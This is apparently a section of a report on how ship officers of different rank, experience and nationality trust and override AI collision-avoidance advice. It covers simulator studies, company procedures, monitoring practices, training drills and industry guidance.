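A "senior" officer may be older, have spent longer at sea, hold a higher rank or know the equipment better. These usually go together, but a 45-year-old who changed careers may be a third officer, and a master with 30 years at sea may be new to a system that a cadet (a trainee officer) has already used at college.

Sea time, rank and familiarity with the system could each affect how an officer responds to a recommendation. An officer with more sea time has more past encounters to compare with a suggested manoeuvre. Higher rank gives an officer the authority to reject the suggestion without asking anyone. Using the system can teach an officer where it fails, but months of good advice can also make checking seem pointless.

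A study that compares officers only by rank can mistake the effect of experience with a system for an effect of rank. Suppose that officers who are new to a system check 80% of its suggestions and those who have used it for six months check 50%, whatever their rank. If 15 of 20 juniors but only 5 of 20 seniors have used it for six months, the juniors will check about 58% of suggestions and the seniors about 73%, so the juniors would look more trusting even though rank had no effect.

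Familiarity is the least studied of the four factors. The Norwegian ferry crews came to trust automatic crossing by watching it work, without any change in rank. The Newcastle and Delft participants spent only about half an hour with the equipment, which is too short to reproduce that change in trust.

### The autopilot failure in the Newcastle simulator

In *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025), 60 male seafarers each kept a half-hour watch in a bridge simulator. They were 30 qualified officers (20 junior and 10 senior) and 30 cadets with at least 12 months at sea, most of whom were about to qualify.

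Just before the watch, each participant saw one of two five-minute training videos. The behavioural video covered situation awareness, complacency and automation bias (the tendency to accept what an automated system indicates without looking for contrary evidence). The technical video explained how autopilots, ECDIS and radar might support autonomous navigation. Fifteen qualified officers and 15 cadets saw each video.

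The ship was on autopilot, steering due west (270°), with one other vessel nearby. Participants had paperwork to complete, and an alarm sounded every five minutes to imitate the noise of a real bridge. After twelve and a half minutes, the gyro compass that supplied the ship's heading began to drift. The ship turned to port by one degree a minute, while the compass still showed 270°.

An officer could discover this by comparing the compass with the second gyro, which was working, or with the ECDIS. Both showed a heading of about 253° by the end of the watch. At 25 minutes, an alarm warned that the ship was too far from her planned track. At 15 knots, she would have been about a third of a mile off track by then, and about two-thirds of a mile off by the end of the watch.

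### Who recognised the fault

Only 18 of the 60 participants recognised the fault, half of them before the off-track alarm. The counts in the table are calculated from the study's percentages, assuming that two of those percentages were swapped. With these counts, the same differences between groups are statistically significant as in the study.

| Group of 15 | Recognised the fault | Did so before the alarm |
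|---|---|---|
| Qualified officers, behavioural video | 10 | 6 |
| Cadets, behavioural video | 5 | 2 |
| Qualified officers, technical video | 3 | 1 |
| Cadets, technical video | 0 | 0 |

The qualified officers did better than the cadets with either video, and 13 of them recognised the fault compared with five cadets. If qualification made no difference, a gap at least this wide would arise by chance about 5% of the time. This somewhat supports the worry about inexperienced officers. But the two groups also differed in sea time and probably age, so the effect of rank is unclear. The comparison is also between trainees and officers of all ranks. Without separate results for the 10 senior officers, it cannot show whether seniors are more sceptical than juniors.

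A cadet may also miss the fault for reasons other than too much trust. They may intend to check the autopilot but be slower to do it, or may not think to compare two compasses. The cadets who saw the behavioural video found the watch more hurried and more physically demanding than either group of qualified officers did, which suggests that differences in practice explain some of the gap.

The video made a bigger difference than rank. Fifteen of the 30 participants who saw the behavioural video recognised the fault, compared with three of the 30 who saw the technical one. According to the study's abstract, behavioural training worked better than technical training even when the technically trained participants were experienced. Five cadets recognised the fault after the behavioural video, compared with three qualified officers after the technical one, but this difference is too small to be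 statistically significant.

It is also unclear how much the behavioural video would help on a real watch. Participants heard about complacency and automation bias minutes before an automated system failed, so the video may have worked as a hint that something would go wrong. An officer who took the same course a month earlier might have forgotten it. The study had no group without a video, so the technical video may have done nothing or even made participants more confident in the equipment.

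When the off-track alarm sounded, 51 participants had not recognised the fault, and only nine of them did so in the remaining five minutes. The researchers suggest alarm fatigue as a cause, because the earlier alarms were unrelated to the fault. Half an hour is a short time for fatigue to develop, but the participants may already have learned to discount alarms at sea. Among those who saw the technical video, cadets agreed more strongly than qualified officers that alarms improved their situation awareness, yet none of these cadets recognised the fault, even after the alarm.

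The other questionnaires did not predict who would notice the fault either. Those who missed it scored slightly higher on questions about the ship and its surroundings, but the difference was not significant. Those who recognised it expressed less trust in automated systems they had trained with, but they answered after the watch, when they had just seen one fail. They were also more willing to admit that tiredness would make them trust automation more. An officer who knows this may be more careful, so agreeing with the statement does not necessarily indicate over-reliance.

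### Who diagnosed it

In response to the fault, 21 participants recorded a malfunction in the logbook and 18 called the captain. Only eight switched the autopilot to the working gyro, and three of those then asked the engine crew to test the steering gear. The researchers count only these three as having diagnosed the fault correctly.

This standard is strict, because an officer who switches to the second gyro has found the source of the wrong heading and can return to the planned course. The steering test is a sensible precaution, but an officer who skips it may still have understood the problem.

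The behavioural video's advantage largely disappears at this stage. Of the 15 people who recognised the fault after watching that video, five switched gyros and two completed the diagnosis. All three who recognised it after watching the technical video switched gyros, and one completed the diagnosis. Those three were all qualified officers, so their success may owe more to experience than to the video, and three people are too few for any firm conclusion. Still, the study suggests that a short course that teaches people to suspect automation does little to help them repair it.

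The same may apply to AI advice. An officer who has learned to doubt a suggested manoeuvre still needs the skill to find a better one. A new officer could learn to doubt the system fairly quickly, but judging a crossing with three ships takes practice.

### Trust in an autonomous ship giving way

In *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation in collision avoidance*, Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) asked 26 mariners to watch a ship that they believed was autonomous, but which an experienced operator was steering from a script. The mariners were four captains, eight first officers, eight second officers, two third officers and four pilots, aged 29 to 55. Half had more than eight years' experience.

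The ship was a 225-metre bulk carrier heading east at 10.5 knots. A container ship was approaching from her starboard side at 12 knots, so the bulk carrier had to give way. Participants saw her avoid a collision in four ways: by turning to starboard early, at the usual time or at the last feasible moment, or by turning to port at the usual time.

After each run, participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 for five stages: the start, routine navigation, the decision to turn, the turn and the end. Trust fell during the decision and the turn, then partly recovered. It was also significantly higher when the ship turned to starboard at the usual time than when it turned to port. Mariners evidently judged the ship by how it manoeuvred as well as by whether it avoided a collision, which is encouraging because a bad manoeuvre can end safely by luck.

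Song and colleagues call the fall in trust sharp, but the average ratings for the five stages ranged only from 3.62 to 3.94. A fall this small, though statistically significant, may not change when an officer would intervene. The experiment could not test this because participants could not intervene.

### Competence and safety as separate judgements

The participants also answered five questions about each run. Four were about how dependable and predictable the ship was, how closely it behaved like a well-trained human operator, and whether it would cope with future encounters. The answers to these four were correlated, so the researchers combined them into one component of trust, system competence. The fifth question, about how unsafe the participant had felt, formed a second component, situational safety.

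The distinction makes sense because an officer might consider a system competent and still feel unsafe while it passes close to another ship. But only one question measured situational safety, and it was the only one of the five worded negatively. Some participants may have misread its scale, which alone could make the answers to it differ from those to the other four.

Ratings of competence correlated moderately with trust at the five stages (0.51 to 0.64). Ratings of safety were related to trust only at the start. The researchers suggest that participants took safety for granted in a controlled experiment. If so, the safety result would not apply on a real bridge, where people have good reason to fear a close pass.

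Trust also appeared to carry over from one stage to the next. Trust ratings for the first two stages had a correlation of 0.69, and those for the decision and the turn had a correlation of 0.90. Someone who distrusted the decision nearly always distrusted the turn that followed. However, participants rated all five stages after the run ended. They already knew about the turn when they rated their "initial" trust, and people tend to give similar answers when they fill in five similar scales in a row. Ratings collected during the run would be better evidence of carry-over.

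### What the Delft analysis attributes to personal background

The researchers tested whether each personal characteristic affected overall trust, and whether it affected how trust changed between stages. The table gives the p-values.

| | Trust overall | Change between stages |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.54 | Below 0.001 |
| Experience at sea | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Rank | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Type of ship | 0.10 | 0.04 |

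Rank made no detectable difference to either. This is slight evidence against the idea that senior officers are more distrustful, but four captains and two third officers are far too few to rule it out.

Experience and age seemed to work in opposite directions. Participants with less than five years' experience gave high, steady trust ratings, while those with more than eight years started lower and fell slightly, which fits the common claim. But participants over 40 gave fairly high and steady ratings, and those under 30 lost the most trust when the ship decided and turned, which is the reverse of the claim. Using age as a measure of experience would have hidden this contradiction. The groups were small. Only five people had less than five years' experience, and everyone in the under-30 group must have been 29.

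Song and colleagues then built a Bayesian network, a set of variables joined by arrows, where each variable's probabilities depend on the variables pointing to it. Initial trust depends on age, experience and type of ship, and trust at each later stage depends on trust at the stage before. The network adds the direction and timing of the turn at the decision stage, and competence and safety at the end. It does not include rank.

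In this network, the type of ship officers have worked on has the strongest influence on initial trust. Experience on tankers makes high initial trust more likely, and experience on general vessels makes it less likely. By the decision stage, background matters less than earlier trust and the choice of manoeuvre. A high competence rating contributes most to high trust at the end.

Background plays a small role in the model partly because age and experience can affect later trust only through initial trust, so their influence fades at each step. Yet the earlier analysis found almost the opposite, with no significant effect of background on overall trust but significant effects on how trust changed along the way. Adding a direct path from age to trust during the turn might have changed the result.

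The sample is also small for a network of this kind. Three age groups, three levels of experience and three types of ship make 27 combinations, but there were only 26 participants. At least one combination therefore had nobody in it, and others must have depended on a single person. The network also uses industry statistics in which 55% of seafarers are over 40, while most of the participants were between 30 and 35, so its predictions for seafarers in general depend heavily on a few older participants.

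A planned study listed in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, may provide a better test of experience. In a bridge simulator, an automated ship will make a deliberately flawed decision, and the study will compare the responses of maritime officers with those of technically trained people from outside shipping. Some participants will receive training in trust calibration. The comparison should help to separate the effects of maritime knowledge from those of technical knowledge, but it will not show differences between ranks, such as third officer and master.

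### When a junior sees the problem and a senior decides

Rank also matters when two people are on the bridge. Suppose that in the crossing encounter the system suggests a turn to starboard, the junior officer agrees, and the master decides to hold course. The junior officer has judged the advice correctly, but the ship will not turn unless he or she speaks up and persuades the master. A record of the voyage would show the override but not the junior officer's agreement with the system.

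The marine insurer Gard blames silence in bridge teams mainly on high "power distance", meaning that less powerful members accept and expect an unequal distribution of power. It believes that juniors feel the effects most, though this is based on its reading of accident reports rather than on measurement. Other evidence suggests that reluctance to challenge is widespread. *Exploring the core of crew resource management course* (Espevik, Saus and Olsen, 2017) cites a survey of 324 bridge officers in which 81% said they were "sometimes" reluctant to question a pilot's decisions and another 12% said they "always" were.

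Espevik and colleagues studied a four-hour course on speaking up, given to navigators on the Norwegian Coastal Express, a passenger and cargo route. Each crew sent its captain, its chief officer and their two assistants. In one exercise, the four had to solve an unfamiliar problem together while blindfolded. After ten minutes, the instructors secretly gave the youngest assistant a vital piece of information that would help only if the others listened. The crew then split into its usual pairs and sailed a difficult stretch of coast in a simulator.

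Navigators' ratings of the course did not differ by position. The researchers had expected captains and chief officers to value it less than their assistants did, because surgeons and airline captains had been less enthusiastic than their subordinates about similar training. The company's managers had also described a very strict hierarchy on board. Of the 39 navigators who rated the course, 35 gave it a high mark overall and 25 gave a high mark for how much they had learned.

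The researchers take this as a sign that the hierarchy may be flatter than they had thought. They may be right, but a difference is hard to detect when nearly everyone gives a high mark. A captain can also enjoy a course on listening and still dismiss a junior's warning afterwards. The researchers did not measure whether anyone spoke up more often after the course.

AI advice could make it easier for a junior officer to challenge the master, because pointing to a predicted CPA of 0.2 miles on the screen is reporting a fact rather than questioning the master's judgement. It could also make a challenge harder if the master and the system agree and only the junior has seen a fishing boat. No study appears to have tested either possibility.

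### Nationality, company and language

No published study appears to compare how officers of different nationalities respond to AI advice. The samples described so far would not allow that comparison. Everyone in the Swedish trial of AIM was Swedish, and 89% of the bridge officers in the Norwegian survey were Norwegian. The Berlin autopilot experiment compared European and Chinese students, but they were not mariners and received no advice.

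The nearest evidence concerns safety behaviour in general. *Safety culture in maritime transport in Norway and Greece* compares, among other things, how often Norwegian and Greek seafarers take risks, break rules, or fail to intervene or report a problem. Working conditions and organisational safety culture were the most important predictors of all these behaviours. National safety culture was the most important predictor only of working while drunk or hungover.

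So for the behaviour closest to challenging a senior, the employer mattered more than the country. If officers from one country seem unusually deferential, it may be because their companies punish people who speak up, or because they are afraid of losing short contracts. They might behave differently at another company. However, the study covered general safety behaviour, and the pattern could be different for responses to a machine's advice.

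Language is a separate matter again. *The Ecological Transformation of Successful Intelligence* describes an analysis of 550 maritime accident investigations, in which communication failures were much more likely when a crew spoke many languages and had a poor command of the shared one. Miscommunication and misinterpretation made up 68% of the errors. The analysis measured language diversity with the Shannon index:

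H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the crew who speak language i. A crew of 20 who all speak the same language scores 0. If 10 speak one language and 10 another, the score is 0.69. If 19 speak one language and one person speaks another, the score is 0.20. The index is therefore a poor measure of how isolated one officer is, and an officer who is the only speaker of a language may find it harder to speak up than anyone in the evenly divided crew.

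The analysis also estimated that better language training, standard phrases and cultural familiarisation could cut the probability of losing a large container ship from about 23% to 3%. These figures come from a model based on accidents and cannot describe ordinary voyages, because far fewer than 23% of those end in the loss of the ship. The model leaves out mixed crews that communicated badly but arrived safely, as well as those that communicated well.

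Researchers could easily mistake a language difficulty for a difference in trust. If a system explains its advice in English, an officer who reads English slowly may follow the advice before finishing the explanation, or stop reading and rely on the radar. A researcher who recorded only the officer's actions might call the first response over-reliance and the second distrust, even though a translated explanation would have changed both.

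Even if national stereotypes were accurate, they would not predict whether officers follow AI navigation recommendations. If officers from one country did defer more to authority, for example, they might follow the system because it seems authoritative, or reject it whenever the master disagrees.

To compare two nationalities fairly, researchers would need to recruit officers from the same company with similar rank, sea time and training, and show them the same advice in a language they read well. If 60% of one group and 75% of the other followed a wrong suggestion, the researchers would need about 150 officers from each country to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

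## How company procedures frame the system's advice

A shipping company's safety management system contains its written procedures for operating ships safely, including rules for the bridge. The company can use these rules to set a minimum passing distance, tell officers when to call the master and decide what managers ashore will see afterwards. These choices affect how much trouble an officer takes on by rejecting an AI navigation system's advice.

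Bridge officers receive many of the rules as orders from the master. Under the University of Washington's *Bridge Watch Turnover Procedure* (2021) for a research ship, the master periodically reviews the ship's standing orders and may add night orders on navigation, weather or whom to call. The watch officers sign both, and the ship keeps the signed night orders for at least 60 days. A company could put an instruction about an AI system in either kind of order.

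### One alert under three company rules

Suppose a company's minimum CPA in open water is 1 mile. At three o'clock on a clear night, own ship is steering north at 15 knots. Another ship, 4 miles to the west and 3.1 miles to the north, is steering east at 14 knots. It will cross astern of own ship, with a CPA of 0.8 miles in about 15 minutes.

The CPA is below the company's limit, so the system raises an alert and suggests a turn of 10° to starboard, which would increase the CPA to 1.3 miles. But the officer has seen the lights of a fishing boat that the system has not detected. The boat is almost stopped, 3 miles away on a bearing of 020°. Own ship would pass 1.0 miles from it on the present course, but only 0.5 miles after the turn.

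The officer therefore has a good reason to hold course. The COLREGs support this because the other ship has own ship on her starboard side, which makes own ship the stand-on vessel if there is a risk of collision. The officer also takes bearings of the other ship, which change from 308° to 302° in six minutes, as they should if she will pass astern.

In the simplest arrangement, the company treats the alert as a second look-out, which officers must check before using their own judgement. Holding course takes no extra work, because a careful officer would make the same check before turning. The weakness is that an officer who silences the alert without looking faces no penalty, and nobody else learns of it.

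Suppose the officer must call the master whenever another ship will pass inside 1 mile. If the officer holds course, they must wake the master and defend the decision. Turning 10° raises the predicted CPA above the limit, so no call is needed. A tired or junior officer might turn just to avoid the call, and pass half a mile from the fishing boat.

The call is still useful, because the master may notice something the officer has missed. A fixed distance is also easier for a junior officer to apply than the watchkeeping code's instruction to call if in doubt, which requires the officer to admit doubt. The company could require a call for every such alert, so that officers could not avoid calling by turning. But with three alerts in each four-hour watch, the master would get six calls between midnight and eight, and might soon treat them as officers treat needless alarms.

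Under a stricter rule, the ship sends the office a record of every pass inside 1 mile, and the officer must explain it in writing. Holding course now means a recorded pass at 0.8 miles and perhaps half an hour of paperwork. If the officer turns, there is nothing to explain, because the system has not detected the boat. Turning also adds less than 20 seconds to the trip if the ship steers 10° to starboard for ten minutes and then 10° to port of its original course for another ten to rejoin its route. Managers would then see a cleaner record if the officer turned, even though turning is the worse decision.

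A written explanation is still useful if someone reads it fairly. Managers can learn from it that the system missed a boat, or that an officer regularly passes close to other ships without a good reason.

The choice of limit also matters. A minimum of 1 mile may be sensible in the open sea but impossible in a channel, where officers would have to make a call or give an explanation for almost every ship they met. Most pilots in IMPA's 2026 survey attributed the bulk of bridge alerts to company policies.

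### Seaspan's feedback to captains

Torsten Pedersen, a former manager at the container ship owner Seaspan, has described one way of using such records. The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill* reports that he expanded Seaspan's use of Orca AI's camera system from small trials to about 100 ships. He now runs ship management for the container line CMA CGM's own ships.

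Pedersen's team concentrated on arrivals and departures, when an error has the worst consequences. They used Orca AI's data to analyse how the ships manoeuvred and gave the captains feedback. They also recognised captains who had performed exceptionally well. Some risky patterns came from pilots' decisions, and the data gave the team a factual starting point for discussing safety with local pilots.

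Pedersen says safety improved immediately, but the article gives no figures and no comparison with other ships. Pedersen led the adoption of the system and is a strong advocate of it, and none of the captains comments on the programme.

As with the NorthStandard data, any improvement may have come from the monitoring rather than the alerts on the bridge. The feedback was about how captains manoeuvred, and Pedersen does not report how often they followed an alert.

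The argument for this kind of feedback is strong even without figures, because a captain who enters port too fast usually gets away with it and may take each safe arrival as proof that the speed was fine. If 40 ships in a fleet slow to 8 knots at a certain buoy and one captain regularly passes it at 12, a manager can point out the difference before anything goes wrong. If all 41 ships pass too close to the same anchorage, the planned approach is probably at fault, and correcting one captain would achieve little.

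Maran Tankers Management has used data in the second way. Ifrah (2025), in *Where next for the 'Human + AI Bridge'?*, reports that Orca AI's data helped shape the company's new policies for approaching ports such as Ningbo in China. Such a policy can help every officer who visits the port, including those who pay little attention to the system's alerts. Ifrah, who works in marketing at Orca AI, adds that Maran's near-miss measures improved markedly over three years, but does not give the numbers.

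Pedersen himself says that owners who hire people "happy with just being on board" will get no benefit from the technology. If he is right, a company that buys the system to make up for weak crews should not expect to match whatever results Seaspan got.

### How monitoring can reward agreement

The main objection to monitoring is that officers may learn to please whoever reads the record. In the night encounter, an officer who follows the suggestion looks better to staff ashore than one who overrides it and stays farther from the fishing boat. Seaspan may have avoided this problem because Pedersen's team analysed manoeuvres in detail, but a company that only counted close passes or rejected suggestions would not avoid it.

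Riviera's *NorthStandard study demonstrates AI navigation support benefits* reports that ships with Orca AI followed safety management procedures more closely in open waters. The same problem makes this result hard to interpret, because an officer who turns towards an undetected boat to keep 1 mile from another ship has also followed the company's limit.

Recognition can also go to the wrong people by chance. Suppose that 100 equally good captains each average two close encounters a quarter, and that these happen independently. In a given quarter, about 14 captains will have none and about five will have five or more. A company that praised the 14 and questioned the five would be responding to luck. Differences between routes would distort the comparison further, because a captain in the China Sea meets far more traffic than one crossing the Pacific.

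Managers could reduce these errors by looking at the whole encounter and asking for the officer's account before judging the decision. They should also review some suggestions that officers followed. If they review 20 overrides a month and no accepted suggestions, every bad decision they find will be an override, and they may conclude that overriding is the problem. Reviewing ten of each would take about the same time and give them a chance of finding officers who comply without checking.

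Bureau Veritas (2026), a class society like Lloyd's Register, defines a "company interface" as company software for remote decision support and monitoring. Its definition of decision support includes recommending specific actions, such as a change of route. Staff ashore could therefore advise officers during a voyage as well as monitor it. An officer who is willing to override a machine may be much less willing to override an employer, even if the person ashore is looking at the same incomplete data.

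Under IMO's new code for autonomous ships, the master keeps overall responsibility at all times, even when not aboard, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*. The code does not cover ordinary crewed ships, but a company could write the same principle into its procedures and tell officers plainly that a message from shore is advice.

### Training officers to disagree

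Permission to override the system is of limited use to an officer who has never practised overriding it. Tsipursky's November 2026 opinion article, *A Bridge Crew's AI Alert Must Become a Judgment Drill*, proposes training junior officers on cases where an independent observation contradicts the system, but it offers no evidence that the training works.

Tsipursky argues that officers using the same system can either become quicker at checking the evidence or learn to recognise the system's conclusions while losing practice at working out where they came from. A company may have few chances during routine voyages to find out which has happened to its officers.

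In the proposed exercise, an AI assistant's summary of the traffic suggests that nothing is wrong. The instructor then reveals something seen by other means that does not fit the summary, and the trainee has to account for the mismatch before choosing which to believe. The instructor looks for four things:

- what the summary actually claims
- which observations would confirm or contradict it
- what remains unknown
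- when the matter must go to the officer or master with authority to decide

If the drill used the night encounter, the summary might show one crossing ship and no other traffic, while the look-out reports a light on the starboard bow. A good trainee would say that the system has detected nothing else, which does not prove that the sea is clear. Binoculars and a second bearing would help to confirm the light, but the trainee would not yet know how the boat was moving or why the system had missed it. The trainee would have to rely on the ship's own procedures to decide when to call the master, so the drill would also expose any gap in them.

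Tsipursky contrasts this with ordinary familiarisation, which may only teach a cadet where to find an alert on the screen. The exercise also deals with false reassurance, which is particularly dangerous because no alarm prompts the officer to check.

However, the instructor gives the trainee the conflicting evidence, while an officer on a real watch has to notice it. Most participants in the Newcastle simulator missed the compass fault, so some drills should leave trainees to find the evidence themselves.

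The system should also be right in some of the drills. If it is wrong in all ten, a trainee can do well by distrusting everything it shows. If it is wrong in five, a trainee who always accepts or always rejects what it shows will be right only half the time. Junior officers should also learn to consider that their own observations may be mistaken, as when they take a distant ship's lights for a nearby fishing boat.

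### Published guidance on disagreement with the system

The International Chamber of Shipping (ICS) describes its handbook on running a bridge, the *Bridge Procedures Guide, Sixth Edition*, as the leading industry guidance and notes that IMO recommends carrying it on all vessels. Cyprus Shipping News' *New ICS guide helps seafarers navigate the digital bridge* (2022) reports that the sixth edition gives guidance on using modern technology safely and effectively in watchkeeping. That aim is promising, but it is not an instruction for an officer who disagrees with an AI system. The edition came out in January 2022, before most of the studies of AI advice.

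Advice about older equipment comes closer to such an instruction. *AIS Assisted Collisions*, from the marine insurer West P&I, warns officers that "the equipment cannot tell you that there is no risk of collision". It tells them not to rely on a single aid, to compare visual bearings with every other source, and to follow the COLREGs, especially Rule 7, if they are still in doubt.

For an AI system, this would mean that an officer can treat an alert as a reason to worry, but shouldn't dismiss an existing worry because the system gives no alert. An officer who has seen the fishing boat should trust that sighting even if the screen is empty.

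West P&I also tells officers to understand where their information comes from, especially when one display is laid over another. If an AI system calculated an alert from AIS data, an officer can confirm it independently with a radar echo or a visual bearing, but not with an AIS symbol in the same place on the radar screen, because both come from the same data.

Insurers' publications about AI itself can be less helpful to an officer. Britannia P&I's *Maritime Digitalisation* (2025) describes Orca AI's system and two others that use cameras, without endorsing any of them. It does not tell officers how to use the systems or what to do when one seems wrong.

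The class societies focus on whether the company understands its system. Anil Kumar Korupoju, a surveyor at the Indian Register of Shipping, argues in *Why AI in maritime safety requires class discipline* (Cyprus Shipping News, 2026) that companies need to document the system's purpose, data sources and limitations, and that bridge procedures and training records should show that officers understand those limitations. He warns that an unexplained risk score often leads officers to rely on the system too much or to dismiss it, but he does not say what an officer should do when he or she disagrees with the system.

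Korupoju also wants companies to keep a record of software versions and to be able to restore an earlier one. An officer who has learned over six months that a system mistakes wave crests for boats may discount its alerts in rough weather, and that habit becomes dangerous if an update fixes the fault. Companies can give officers a chance to adjust by telling them what has changed. *Applying Human Readiness Levels in Maritime Systems*, from ABS, another class society, similarly recommends matching procedures and training to the maturity of the technology.

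The table applies the COLREGs, the watchkeeping code and West P&I's advice to three kinds of disagreement. None of these sources was written for AI, so the middle column is an inference.

| Disagreement | What existing rules and advice support | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The system reports a danger that the officer cannot confirm | Compare visual bearings, radar and other sources, and treat any remaining doubt as a risk of collision | How long to keep checking before acting |
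| The officer sees a danger that the system does not report | Act on the observation | Whether to report the system's failure, and to whom |
| Both recognise the danger but favour different manoeuvres | Choose a safe manoeuvre that complies with the COLREGs | Whether a confident officer must call the master or record a reason |

A company could fill the first gap with a deadline, for example by telling officers to treat an unconfirmed danger as real if they have not confirmed it or ruled it out 12 minutes before the CPA. In the earlier daylight encounter, where own ship had to give way to a ship crossing from starboard, the deadline would have fallen 4.5 minutes after the start, when a 30° turn to starboard would still have given a CPA of 0.9 miles. A deadline would not suit a small boat that appears two minutes ahead, so the company would need a separate instruction for late detections.

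The last gap has the most effect on how much trouble it is to override the system. The watchkeeping code's instruction to call the master when in doubt may not apply to an officer who confidently rejects a suggestion. A company that wanted to hear about such cases could ask for a short note after the watch, which would be less trouble than a call at night and would not delay the manoeuvre.

No merchant shipowner appears to have published its instructions for an officer who disagrees with an AI system. Some may have unpublished instructions, since companies usually keep their procedures private. But Ifrah reports a survey by the research firm Thetius in which only 11% of 130 maritime companies had an AI policy or training programme. That is about 14 companies, and some of their policies may deal with office software.

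International rules may not fill the gap soon. In its *Union submission to the 111th session* (2026), the European Commission asks the IMO to develop performance standards for AI in navigation and communication equipment by 2028. It argues that neither SOLAS nor the International Safety Management (ISM) Code, under which companies maintain their safety management systems, provides a comprehensive way to assess such equipment. It also warns that crews may accept a system's errors without question or disregard its valid warnings.

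The proposed standards would apply to manufacturers seeking approval for their equipment. They could lead to manuals that better explain a system's behaviour and limits, but they would not set procedures on board. According to DNV's *IMO III 12*, IMO has also begun to revise its guidelines for implementing the ISM Code. Those guidelines would be a more natural place for a model instruction for officers who disagree with the system.
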